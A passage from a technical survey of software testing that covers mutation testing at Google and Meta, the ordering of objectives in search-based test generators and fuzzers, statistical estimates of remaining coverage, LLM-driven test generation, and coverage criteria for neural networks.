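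In the 5,000 sampled code changes, allowing only one mutant per line cut the median number of mutants per change from 820 to 77, and also skipping arid code cut it to 7. Choosing the type of mutation by past performance instead of at random made a mutant over 40% more likely to survive and almost 50% more likely to receive a "Please fix".

The full evaluation covered almost 17 million mutants from about 777,000 changes, and reviewers saw 2.1 million of those mutants. The share that developers found productive rose from 15% to about 80%, which Petrović and colleagues attribute mainly to the three early groups of rules. Later refinements raised it to 89%. The share still varies by language, and over the whole period it was 87% for Java and 71% for Python.

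These shares are calculated from only the 66,798 mutants on which developers clicked a button, about 3% of the 2.1 million. Developers may ignore a mutant they find mildly pointless, so the true productive share could be well below 89%.

### What developers do with the mutants

Developers might kill the particular mutants they are shown and learn nothing else. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) looked for wider effects in 14.7 million mutants from 446,604 files. Their control group was a sample of 3.4 million files from projects where developers saw coverage but no mutants. For each change to a file, they counted the edits to its tests and the earlier changes in which the file had received reports.

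The more often a file had received mutants, the more its developers edited its tests in later changes. The rank correlation was 0.9, where 1 would mean that the average number of edits always rose with exposure. In the control group, the correlation was weakly negative. Mutants also became less likely to survive as a file went through more rounds. This was true even of mutants in newly written code, so the tests also killed mutants other than the ones that prompted them.

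The study was not randomised, though. Projects choose whether to switch the system on, and teams that do may already care more about testing. The researchers found that neither larger changes nor a wish for higher coverage could explain the trend, but their checks don't rule out an existing difference between the teams.

*Please fix this mutant*, by Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, followed 2,806 mutants from when reviewers could first see them until the developer merged the change. By then, tests had killed 38% of all the mutants and 60% of those marked "Please fix". Tests had also killed 12% to 30% of the mutants marked "Not useful", depending on the size of the change. Few developers would write a test just to kill a mutant marked "Not useful", so tests written for other reasons probably account for a good part of the 38%. The sample deliberately includes far more mutants with clicks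 than usual, so 38% isn't the rate for Google as a whole.

The researchers then read 51 reviews in which tests eventually killed every mutant marked "Please fix". In 33 of them, the author simply added or changed a test. In 13, the author first reorganised the code, often by moving complicated logic into a separate function, because the existing structure made the mutant hard or impossible to kill. They also read 60 reviews in which the "Please fix" mutants were still alive at the end:

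| What happened | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The author argued against writing the test | 27 |
| The author agreed but put it off | 16 |
| The author tried, but the test didn't kill the mutant | 14 |
| Other tests, which the system doesn't run, already killed it | 3 |

The 14 failed attempts went unnoticed because the system lost track of a mutant when its line moved, and 64% of the mutants moved during review. Google has since added a way to follow the code as it moves.

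### Predicting a mutant's value

Google learns from clicks, but a small project won't have many. Researchers have also tried to predict a mutant's value from the code around it, because selective mutation, described earlier, found no fixed set of changes that worked well on every program.

Just, Kurtz and Ammann (2017), in *Inferring Mutant Utility from Program Context*, explain the idea with a function that finds the smallest number in a list:

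```
1  min = numbers[0]
2  for (i = 1; i < length; i = i + 1)
3      if numbers[i] < min
4          min = numbers[i]
5  return min
```

Lines 2 and 3 each contain a "<" that a tool can change to "not equal". On line 2, this makes an equivalent mutant, because i goes up by one each time and still stops at the same point. On line 3, it makes a mutant that returns the last number in the list instead of the smallest. This mutant is a dominator, so it is among the most useful in the function. A tool that treats every "<" the same way will therefore either waste effort on line 2 or miss the useful mutant on line 3.

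Just and colleagues found the same pattern in a Java library with a thorough test suite. Of 508 mutants that changed "<" to "not equal", 292 (57%) survived the tests. The researchers treated these survivors as equivalent to the original code. Of the 165 that were in the condition of a "for" loop, 154 (93%) survived.

They then tried to predict, for 129 kinds of change, which mutants would be equivalent, which would crash every test that reached them, and which would be close to dominators. Knowing only the kind of change reduced the prediction error by 6%, 10% and 3% respectively, compared with guessing the average value for every mutant. Adding the surrounding statement, the neighbouring nodes and the data types raised the reductions to 23%, 19% and 8%. Context helps, but most of the variation remains unexplained, especially for dominators.

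In *Prioritizing Mutants to Guide Mutation Testing*, Kaufman, Featherman and colleagues (2022) value a mutant by the probability that a test written to kill it also kills a dominator. They estimate this from existing tests, as the share of the tests killing the mutant that also kill a dominator. In the earlier example with mutants A to J and four tests, C scores 1 because it is a dominator. E isn't a dominator, but it also scores 1 because both tests that kill it also kill a dominator. All four tests kill H and I, but test 2 kills no dominator, so they score 0.75. J scores 0 because no test kills it.

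A developer needs the score before writing the tests, so Kaufman and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict it from the code. They used 182,498 mutants from nine Java projects and repeated Kurtz and colleagues' simulation of a tester, described earlier, except that they used the model to pick the next surviving mutant instead of picking at random. At each step, the simulated tester either writes a new test or labels the mutant equivalent.

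For one class in a Java library, killing three-quarters of the dominators took about 50 steps in the ideal order, at most 60 in the model's order, and about 100 in random order. Over all the projects, the model closed a third of the gap between random and ideal order, with individual projects ranging from 11% to 45%. *PRIMG* (2025) uses the same measure to choose mutants for a language model that writes tests.

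The simulation counts every mutant that no existing test kills as equivalent, and its score does not use real faults. Kaufman and colleagues left real faults out because any set of known faults contains only some of the faults that could occur, and a ranking based on it might leave whole parts of a program untested.

### Choosing by the harm a failure would do

Developers can also start from the failures that their company most wants to avoid, as in Foster and colleagues' system at Meta, described earlier. The system gives a language model a description of a concern, which was privacy in the published trial, and the code change behind a past bug. The model then writes a similar bug into each method of a class. The system keeps a bug only if the code compiles and the existing tests miss it, and then has the model write a test that fails on the buggy version and passes on the original.

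Over about nine weeks in late 2024, the system processed 10,795 classes and generated 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and produced 571 tests. Because 277 of the tests executed no new lines, a tool that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded nearly half. An older system at Meta, which targets uncovered lines, produced tests for 32% of the classes, compared with 5% for the newer system. However, the older system's tests killed only 2.4% of the privacy mutants, compared with 15% for the newer system's.

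However, engineers thought only 36% of the tests they reviewed were possibly or definitely related to privacy. They accepted many of the others because those tests covered untested code or checked a tricky special case.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests only for the code changes most likely to cause a severe failure, as predicted by a model trained on past changes. In the more successful of its two versions, a language model infers what the developer intended and lists ways the change could go wrong. The system turns each risk into a mutant, a copy of the old code with that bug added, and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutant. If one of these tests also fails on the new code, the developer may have introduced that bug, or may have changed the behaviour on purpose.

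This version found a failing test for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 3.6% for tests written without any knowledge of the change. Becker and colleagues contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes and confirmed 8 real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. Four in five reports were therefore false alarms, though engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss one. Becker and colleagues attribute the high share of serious bugs to the targeting, but they had no comparison group of changes that the risk model had not flagged.

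### Coverage of changed lines

Most teams use ordinary coverage instead of mutants, and face the same choice. On Google's testing blog, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) say there is no ideal coverage figure, but call 60% acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary. They advise against setting one target for every team, because a product's owners know best what it needs, and because engineers may stop at the target even when more tests would be wise.

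Google gives more weight to coverage of the lines in each change. Suppose that tests cover 900 of a file's 1,000 lines, and a developer adds 50 lines of which the tests run only 10. Coverage of the file falls from 90% to 87%, which still looks high, but coverage of the new lines is 20%, so the reviewer can see that most of the new code is untested. Ivanković (2014) describes an early version of the display, with covered lines in light green and uncovered ones in orange. Developers see it before the change joins the shared code, when they are most likely to act on it. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Just and Fraser, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google was measuring coverage for a billion lines of code a day in seven languages.

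Some uncovered lines matter more than others. A system called Productive Coverage picks out uncovered code that resembles code that developers elsewhere at Google have tested or that runs often in live services. If most developers test a certain kind of error handling, an untested instance of it is probably an oversight. Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) report in *Productive Coverage* that the system led to better tests than a strong baseline, made reviews slightly more efficient and prevented some defects, without slowing down coding. Choosing code by its resemblance to tested code repeats any blind spots that developers share.

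### Which functions to test first

A team with a large old program and few tests has to decide what to test first. Shihab and colleagues (2010, 2011) ranked functions by their development history and checked which rankings picked functions that later needed bug fixes. They recommend starting with functions that are large, change often, or have needed many fixes.

The opposite approach is to leave out the functions least likely to fail. In *Too trivial to test?*, Niedermayr, Röhm and Wagner (2019) looked for methods so simple that they rarely contain faults, such as those that only return a stored value. They used data on past faults in six Java projects to derive rules for identifying these methods. The rules selected between 32% and 44% of the methods, and those selected were about six times less likely than the others to contain a fault.

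If a team skips 40% of its methods because they are six times less likely to be faulty than the rest, the skipped methods will still include about a tenth of the faulty ones (0.4 × 1 out of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6). That is a good trade-off for a team that can't test everything, but a poor one if a fault in those methods could hurt someone. Relying on history has the same drawback, since a function that nobody has touched for years may still fail when another part of the program starts to use it differently.

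### What the choices can hide

Google's rules involve similar trade-offs. One rule skips mutants in routine Java methods such as "equals", which decides whether two objects count as the same. Petrović and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can contain bugs, but developers kept marking the mutants "Not useful". If a programmer forgets to compare one of the fields, the program will treat objects that differ only in that field as identical, and no mutant will prompt a test that reveals the bug.

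The appendix to their paper labels each rule as sound or unsound, but even a sound rule can hide faults, because soundness mostly means that the rule reliably recognises the code it is meant to skip. The rule for configuration settings is sound in this sense, and one of the mutants it prevents changes a deadline of 5 × 60 seconds to 5 + 60. If a programmer made that mistake, the program would give up after 65 seconds instead of five minutes. Ordinary tests rarely check such values, so the team would have to find the error by reading the code or watching the running service.

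Testing only the changed lines can also miss bugs, because a change can break code that the developer didn't touch. Some researchers therefore select mutants that the change affects. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a finding that these mutants correlate more strongly with real bugs than mutants sampled evenly from the program.

The best evidence on how much Google's choices miss comes from the 2021 study of testing habits. Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 recently fixed high-priority bugs and generated mutants on the lines each fix affected. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), the tests that came with the fix caught at least one mutant that the earlier tests had missed. If the system had shown that mutant when the bug first appeared, the developer might have written a test that exposed the bug.

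The 70% figure is probably too high, because a developer could kill the same mutant with a different test that doesn't expose the bug. The researchers also generated every mutant on each line, whereas reviewers see at most one per line. They argue that tests usually kill either all the mutants on a line or none of them, which is true in general, but line 3 of the ticket function is an exception.

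They also examined 50 of the 459 bugs that no mutant matched. For 23 of them, no obvious kind of small change would have helped, for example because the programmer had implemented the wrong algorithm correctly. Stronger or additional kinds of change might have caught the other 27, but would have given developers many more mutants to read. The arid rules stayed on throughout the experiment, so it gives no estimate of how many bugs those rules hide.

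Developers' approval can't fill that gap because it measures something else. In Meta's privacy trial, WhatsApp engineers accepted 56% of the tests and Messenger engineers accepted 90%, although the WhatsApp group rated slightly more of the tests as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues attribute the difference to team culture. Becker and colleagues' eight confirmed bugs are more direct evidence, but nobody knows how many bugs went undetected in the changes that the risk model didn't select.

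Google also can't use clicks to tell whether its rules suppress useful mutants. Once a rule suppresses a class of mutants, developers never see them, so nobody can click "Please fix" on one that mattered. A bad rule would therefore raise the productive share as easily as a good one if it removed mutants that developers dislike. Google could check its rules by showing reviewers a small random sample of the suppressed mutants, or by repeating the experiment on the 1,502 bugs with the rules switched off.

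## How do automated test generators order their objectives?

A developer can dismiss a pointless objective at a glance, but a test generator can't, and it usually has a fixed amount of time. Suppose it has ten minutes for a file with 100 branches. If it works on each branch until it succeeds, the first infeasible one uses up all the remaining time. If it allows six seconds per branch, 20 infeasible branches waste two minutes, and a branch that needs ten seconds stays uncovered.

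A limit based on progress works better than a fixed one. Neatest generates tests for games written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. It pursues one statement or branch at a time and switches to another after ten rounds of search without improvement (van Cuyck, Feldmeier and colleagues, *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution*, 2026). This limits the effort spent on each infeasible objective, but it still scales badly to programs with thousands of branches. Other generators therefore pursue many objectives at once.

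### Measuring how close a test came

To make progress, a search has to know which of two failed tests came closer. Suppose that the cinema gives a discount to groups with a voucher code:

```
1  discount = 0
2  if people >= 20
3      if code == 4821
4          discount = 50
```

Random codes would almost never match. The usual solution combines two measures. The branch distance is how far a condition is from having the required outcome, so a group of 12 has a distance of 8 from the true branch on line 2. The approach level is the number of decisions that still separate the run from the one the objective belongs to. Neatest adds them up as follows, where d is the branch distance and a lower score is better:

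score = approach level + d ÷ (d + 1)

The second term is always below 1, so getting past another decision improves the score more than any change in distance. For the discount on line 4, a group of 12 scores 1 + 8/9, or 1.89. A group of 23 with the code 4000 reaches line 3 and scores just under 1. The search can then change the code step by step towards 4821. A true-or-false condition, such as whether the customer is a member, gives no such guidance.

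### Optimising the whole suite

Fraser and Arcuri (2013), in *Whole Test Suite Generation*, targeted all branches at once, so they did not have to choose between them. Their Java tool, EvoSuite, uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. Each candidate is an entire test suite, and its score is the sum of the distances from each branch to the suite's closest test. An infeasible branch adds about the same amount to every suite's score, so it has little influence on which suites are kept.

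On 1,741 Java classes, EvoSuite achieved up to 188 times the branch coverage of an older search that targeted one branch at a time, with test suites up to 62% smaller. Rojas, Fraser and colleagues found some objectives that only the older search covered, but far more that it alone missed.

The sum can also improve when a suite loses coverage. For example, a change may bring three branches closer to being covered but remove the only test for a fourth. An archive prevents this loss by saving every test that covers something new and removing the covered objective from the sum. Rojas and colleagues found that using an archive made whole-suite search more effective overall.

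### Waiting for the outer branch

The Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA) scores single tests instead of suites and keeps a separate score for each uncovered branch. The test closest to covering a branch gets the top rank, even if it does badly on the others, so the search always keeps it. *Automated Test Case Generation as a Many-Objective Optimisation Problem*, by Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella (2018), introduced a refinement called DynaMOSA, which adds a branch to the search only after a test has covered the branch it depends on.

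On the voucher example, a search might go like this:

| Test | Branches newly covered | Objectives still in the search |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none | line 2 true, line 2 false |
| 12 people, code 4000 | line 2 false | line 2 true |
| 23 people, code 4000 | line 2 true, line 3 false | line 3 true |
| 23 people, code 4821 | line 3 true | none |

MOSA would include both branches of line 3 from the start. For any group smaller than 20, each branch's score is exactly 1 more than the score for "line 2 true". All three scores rank these tests in the same order, so the two extra objectives take time to process without adding guidance. Ten nested "if" statements would have 18 such extra objectives at the start.

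DynaMOSA also saves the time that MOSA would spend on code inside an infeasible branch, because it never adds the objectives in that code to the search. It does add the infeasible branch itself, which then stays in the search.

Panichella and colleagues compared the algorithms on 346 Java classes. DynaMOSA achieved higher branch coverage than whole-suite search with an archive in 28% of the classes, and higher than MOSA in 19%, with 8% more coverage on average in both cases. In most classes, adding objectives in this order brought no clear gain, probably because many classes have little nesting or are easy to cover.

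The method also requires knowing which objectives depend on which. The flow graph shows these dependencies within one function, but they aren't easy to work out for every criterion. *Generating Class-Level Integration Tests Using Call Site Information* (2020) describes CLING, a generator whose criterion requires tests to cover pairs of branches in two different classes. Covering one pair doesn't depend on covering another, so CLING uses a version of MOSA instead.

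### Moving away from objectives that don't improve

An infeasible objective can still harm MOSA's search, because some test is always the closest to it and keeps a place in the population. *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation* (Arcuri, 2019) addresses this by tracking progress. For each objective, MIO stores up to ten of the best tests so far. At each step, it either creates a random test or picks an uncovered objective and alters one of its stored tests.

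To pick the objective, MIO uses a counter for each one:

1. Whenever MIO takes a test from an objective's store, that objective's counter goes up by one.
2. Whenever a better test enters the store, the counter returns to zero.
3. MIO always picks the uncovered objective with the lowest counter.

The check "price < 0" in the ticket function can never be true because the lowest price is 6. Once a test produces that price, no later test can come closer, so the check's counter only rises. The counter for the voucher code returns to zero each time a test gets nearer to 4821. If the price counter is at 5 and the voucher counter is at 0, MIO works on the voucher until five attempts in a row bring no improvement.

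MIO also narrows its search as time runs out. By default, halfway through the budget it stops creating random tests, keeps only the best test for each objective, and alters the same test up to ten times in a row. Arcuri reasons that a tester gains nothing from a suite that comes close to covering 100 objectives but covers none, so covering even one is better.

In one of Arcuri's experiments, each search could run 1,000 tests and had ten feasible objectives plus a varying number of infeasible ones. With 20 infeasible objectives, MIO covered nearly 80% of the feasible ones, while MOSA, whole-suite search and random search covered almost none. With 100 infeasible objectives, MIO still covered nearly 40%. MIO lost most of its advantage when Arcuri switched off the counters.

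The comparison disadvantaged whole-suite search, as Arcuri concedes. The first population in whole-suite search contained about 1,250 tests, more than the entire budget, so it was in effect a random search. With a budget of 5,000 tests on three small numerical functions, the differences were much smaller. On a triangle program, MIO covered 38.9 statements and branches on average, MOSA 37.8 and whole-suite search 35.7. The experiment did not include DynaMOSA. MIO suits larger systems with many unrelated objectives, and it is the default in EvoMaster, a tool that tests web services, according to *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025).

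A counter can't show whether an objective is infeasible or has a misleading score. In a Scratch game that van Cuyck and colleagues describe, the player has to touch a door behind a wall. The score rewards getting closer to the door, so the search gets stuck at the wall, because going round it means moving away first. They let a tester draw a simple model of the game with waypoints, which become the objectives in order. On 13 games, this raised branch coverage by 7% compared with objectives taken from the code. They also switched off the ten-round limit because they assumed the tester had chosen only feasible objectives.

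### Rare code and chosen places

Many fuzzers work without a list of objectives. AFL, one of the best known, starts from a few sample inputs and alters them at random. If an altered input makes the program execute code in a new way, AFL keeps it as a "seed" for further changes. AFL never targets a particular branch, so it spends no time specifically on infeasible ones. Instead, it has to set how many new inputs to make from each seed.

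This matters because most altered inputs end up in the same few places. If a program reads image files, nearly every random change produces a file that it rejects with the same error message. AFLFast, a 2016 modification of AFL, gives more time to seeds that follow rarely used paths. The number of inputs it makes from a seed is proportional, up to a maximum, to

2ˢ ÷ f

where s is how many times the fuzzer has already picked the seed, and f is how many inputs have followed the same path. Suppose that AFLFast has picked two seeds three times each, and that 80,000 inputs have followed the path of one and 80 that of the other. The second seed gets 1,000 times as many new inputs, unless it hits the maximum. Because of the 2ˢ, a seed gets twice as many inputs each time the fuzzer returns to it, as long as its path stays rare.

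AFLGo, a 2017 fuzzer, steers the search towards a place the tester chooses, such as a line a developer has just changed. Before fuzzing, it counts the calls and jumps between each part of the program and that place. A seed's distance is an average over the parts it executes. AFLGo treats all seeds much alike at first, then generates more and more inputs from the closest ones. If no input can reach the chosen place, it has the same problem as a generator stuck on one infeasible branch.

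### Estimating what is left to find

A fuzzer can run indefinitely, and each new discovery tends to take more inputs than the one before, so someone has to decide when to stop. The coverage ratio is little help if nobody knows how much of the program the fuzzer can reach. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to this problem. Ecologists use the rare species in a sample of rainforest insects to estimate how many species the sample missed. *STADS* treats each input as an insect and the path it follows as its species, so the same method can estimate how many paths the fuzzer has missed.

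The chance that the next input follows a new path is roughly the number of paths that exactly one input has followed, divided by the number of inputs so far. This is the Good-Turing estimate. It works because any of these inputs, had it come last, would have found a new path only if no other input had followed that path. If 50 of a million inputs each followed a path that no other input did, the chance is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000.

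If errors count as species too, the estimate can also be used when a run has found no errors. Any first error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it finds any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error. The bound applies to inputs from the same fuzzer, and an attacker who studies the code would choose inputs quite differently.

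Branches need a slightly different method, because one input covers many of them. The fuzzer's run is divided into intervals of, say, 15 minutes, and the tester counts how many intervals covered each branch. If f₁ branches appear in exactly one interval and f₂ in exactly two, an estimator called Chao2 puts the number of reachable branches still unseen at about

f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose that a program has 5,000 branches and the fuzzer has covered 3,000 of them, 40 in exactly one interval and 20 in exactly two. About 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40 reachable branches are then left. The coverage ratio is 60%, but the fuzzer has covered about 98.7% of the estimated 3,040 reachable branches. A team could decide to stop at 98% of the estimated total, without proving any of the other branches infeasible. Treating each mutant as a species gives an estimate of how many mutants are killable, without judging them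 one by one.

Böhme also suggested using such estimates to divide time between programs. In 2018 Google's OSS-Fuzz service gave each of more than 50 projects about the same amount of time, although some runs stopped making progress within hours and others kept making progress for days.

The estimates rest on assumptions that fuzzers often break. The standard model assumes that inputs are independent and that the chance of covering a given branch stays the same throughout the run. But AFL builds new inputs from successful old ones, so those chances change. If a large part of a program runs only after an input passes a difficult check, the fuzzer may find almost nothing new before that happens, and the estimate will make the run look nearly finished. One lucky input could then open up thousands of branches. The estimates also count only code that this fuzzer can reach in this set-up, so they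 exclude code that needs a database connection if there is no database.

Böhme tested the approach by running AFL on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate despite AFL's changing behaviour, and they improved with more inputs. That experiment counted paths. Estimates of reachable branches are harder to check because nobody knows the true number for a large program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) plans two tests of 12 estimators. One uses large generated programs that include code known to be unreachable, so the true number is known. The other uses 32 real programs and changes the interval, for example from 15 minutes to 60, which should have little effect on a reliable estimate. The paper presents the method but no results yet, so it is still unclear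 how far a team can trust such a stopping rule.

### Tracking objectives with a language model

Language models can often write tests for branches that are hard to reach by search, because they can work out from the code what objects and data a test needs. But they lose track of what they have done. In recent generators, the model writes some tests, a tool runs them, and the results go into the next prompt as text. PANTA's prompts include poorly covered paths, and MUTGEN's include surviving mutants. Wang, Xu and Briand (2026) argue in *TATG* that without a record of each objective, later rounds may repeat finished work and leave difficult branches untouched.

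Their system, TATG, keeps such a record for a single Java method at a time. Its initial objectives come from static analysis, which examines the code without running it, and a language model then looks for any that the analysis missed. They include each outcome of a decision, each way of handling an error, boundary values, and the states that an object must be in before the test begins. More objectives come from running the tests:

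- a test that fails to compile or run
- a line or branch that the tests missed
- a test that executes the code but checks too little
- a mutant that survives or that no test reaches

Each record describes the set-up a test needs, the call to make, the kind of result to check, and a condition that a tool can verify. The condition for a branch is that the coverage report shows it as covered, and the condition for a mutant is that a test kills it. Once the condition holds, TATG marks the objective as satisfied and skips it in later rounds. If attempts repeatedly fail to run or to reach the code, TATG marks the objective as blocked and drops it. The number of tests it requests in each round depends on how many objectives are still active.

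TATG works on coverage for up to five rounds, then on mutants for up to five more. Google's system follows a similar order because it doesn't mutate uncovered lines. Wang and colleagues tested the order by skipping the coverage stage and spending all ten rounds on mutants. The mutation score fell from about 65% to 23% with one language model and to 21% with another.

Wang and colleagues compared TATG with other generators on 141 complex Java methods, using the same two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over both models, TATG beat PANTA by 22 percentage points on line coverage, 20 on branch coverage and 38 on mutation score. PANTA doesn't use mutants, so the gap in mutation score partly reflects a difference in aims. TATG's coverage stage alone, with half as many rounds as PANTA, was ahead by about 9 points on line coverage and 5 on branch coverage. When they replaced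 TATG's mutation stage with MUTGEN and kept the coverage stage, the mutation score was only about 3 points lower.

Even those smaller gains can't be credited to tracking alone, because TATG also gives the model more detailed instructions for each objective. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version without tracking. They expected it to do much worse, since the instructions and the tracking use the same records.

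Another comparison is with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant that keeps its own history of a session. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of its usual models, it reached 68% branch coverage and a mutation score of 62%, while TATG reached 71% and 65%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But TATG reached higher line coverage (80% against 69%), with a third as many tests and less than half as much text for the model to process.

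EvoSuite reached only 10% branch coverage on the same methods, largely because it failed to produce valid tests for code with complicated dependencies. A good order of objectives is of little use if the generator can't build the objects that a test needs. The language models were better at building these objects, but TATG marks an objective as blocked after several failed attempts, so a blocked objective may be infeasible, or a stronger model might cover it.

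## What are the test objectives of a neural network?

Statement coverage is of little use for a network because almost any input runs nearly all of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured this on fifteen networks with tasks such as reading handwritten digits, steering a car and spotting malicious PDF files. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of Python code behind each network, and for most networks a single input was enough.

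Researchers have therefore looked elsewhere for test objectives. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and describes criteria based on a network's internal states, inputs and outputs. The earliest criteria use the internal states, in practice the activations.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed the first of these, neuron coverage. It has one objective for each neuron, and a test meets the objective if the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold t:

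neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one test input ÷ all neurons

(The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs, but the text makes clear that one input is enough.) The objective fits the label format from ordinary software, with the neuron as the location and "activation > t" as the condition. It is weaker than requiring tests to cover both branches of a decision, because no test has to leave the neuron inactive.

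Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron tends to detect a particular feature. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. The network might mistake a red-nosed clown for a car, and ordinary test pictures would be unlikely to include one. Full neuron coverage wouldn't guarantee one either, because an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the other, so both objectives are met without any picture that activates the two together.

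The result also depends heavily on the threshold. LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, has 52 neurons by Pei and colleagues' count. With a threshold of 0.75, the standard 10,000 test images covered 30 of them (57.7%). With a threshold of 0, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reports covering all 52 with two generated images. *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria* (Gao and Han, 2019) reports that average coverage fell from about 95% at the lowest threshold to zero at the highest, both on networks for digits and on networks for photographs.

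### Dividing up the training range

A single threshold treats an activation just above it the same as a far larger one. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) proposed finer criteria, most of which are based on each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data.

- k-multisection neuron coverage, or section coverage for short, divides this range into k equal sections. Each section is an objective, and a test meets it if the neuron's activation falls inside.
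- Neuron boundary coverage has two objectives per neuron, an activation below the training range and one above it.
- Strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper of those two.
- Top-k neuron coverage doesn't use the training range. It has one objective per neuron, which is to be among the k most active neurons in its layer on at least one test. Here k is a small number, such as 1, 2 or 3.

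The first two ratios are:

section coverage = sections that at least one test reaches ÷ (k × number of neurons)

boundary coverage = outside regions that at least one test reaches ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, where a pattern records the k most active neurons in every layer for one input. This is the closest objective here to path coverage, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of layers, as the number of paths does with the number of branches. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has 10³⁰ possible patterns even when k is 1. Ma and colleagues report the number of patterns reached instead of a ratio. On VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns, so almost every new image counted as new behaviour.

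### Two neurons and three images

Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, A and B. On the training data, A's activation ranged from 0 to 8 and B's from 0 to 4. A tester runs three images:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Training range | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Image 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Image 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Image 3 | 6.5 | 5 |

With a threshold of 0, both neurons are active on at least one image, so neuron coverage is 100%. With a threshold of 6, only A is active on any image, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 8, neither is, so coverage is 0%.

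For section coverage with k = 4, A's sections are 2 wide and B's are 1 wide. Image 1 puts A in its first section and B in its fourth. Image 2 puts A in its fourth section and B in its first. Image 3 also puts A in its fourth section, but it takes B above its training range, so it reaches none of B's sections. The three images therefore reach two of the four sections for each neuron, and section coverage is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

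| Criterion | Objectives | Met | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 6 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 8 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Section coverage, k = 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Section coverage, k = 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Section coverage, k = 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% |
| Boundary coverage | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 | 1 | 50% |
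| Top-1 neuron coverage | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Coverage from the same three images ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the criterion and its settings. Some objectives may also be infeasible. If these neurons replace negative sums with zero, as many neurons do, no input can produce an activation below 0, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

In practice there is a further complication. Layers can produce numbers on very different scales, so Pei and colleagues rescale the activations in a layer for each input, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. For image 3, A becomes 1 and B becomes 0, because 5 is lower than 6.5. If the tester ran only images 2 and 3, B would count as never activated, although image 3 gave it a higher activation than anything in the training data. After rescaling, the test is really whether a neuron is active compared with its neighbours. (Layers usually have many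 more than two neurons, so the effect is less extreme.)

The number of tests also limits section coverage, since one input can reach at most one section of each neuron. On VGG-19, Ma and colleagues' 5,000 images reached 32.2% of the sections with k = 1,000, but only 13.5% with k = 10,000. With k = 10,000, 5,000 images can reach at most 50% of the sections, and would reach about 39% if they landed in sections at random. A low figure may therefore mean only that there are too few tests for the chosen k.

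Boundary coverage also has an adjustable setting, the amount by which each neuron's training range is widened. Ma and colleagues widened each range by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the neuron's activation varies) at both ends. On LeNet-4, a digit reader with 148 neurons, this cut the boundary coverage of the test images from 9.1% to 0.3%, or from 27 objectives met to one.

### Pairs of neurons

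Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC to test the effect of one neuron on another, which none of the ratios so far measures. They treat each neuron as a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Under MC/DC, a tester has to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. The network version has an objective for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, and each objective takes two inputs to meet.

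A condition is true or false, but an activation is a number, so Sun and colleagues had to define what counts as a change. Their first answer uses the sign of a neuron's weighted sum, with zero counting as positive. Two inputs meet the objective for a pair, under what they call sign-sign coverage, if:

1. the condition neuron's sign changes from one input to the other,
2. every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its sign, and
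3. the decision neuron's sign changes.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes two numbers as input. One layer has three neurons, and the decision neuron in the next layer computes 2 × (neuron 1) − 7 × (neuron 2) + 1 × (neuron 3). The table shows the weighted sums. The network replaces negative sums with zero before passing them on.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Decision neuron |
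|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

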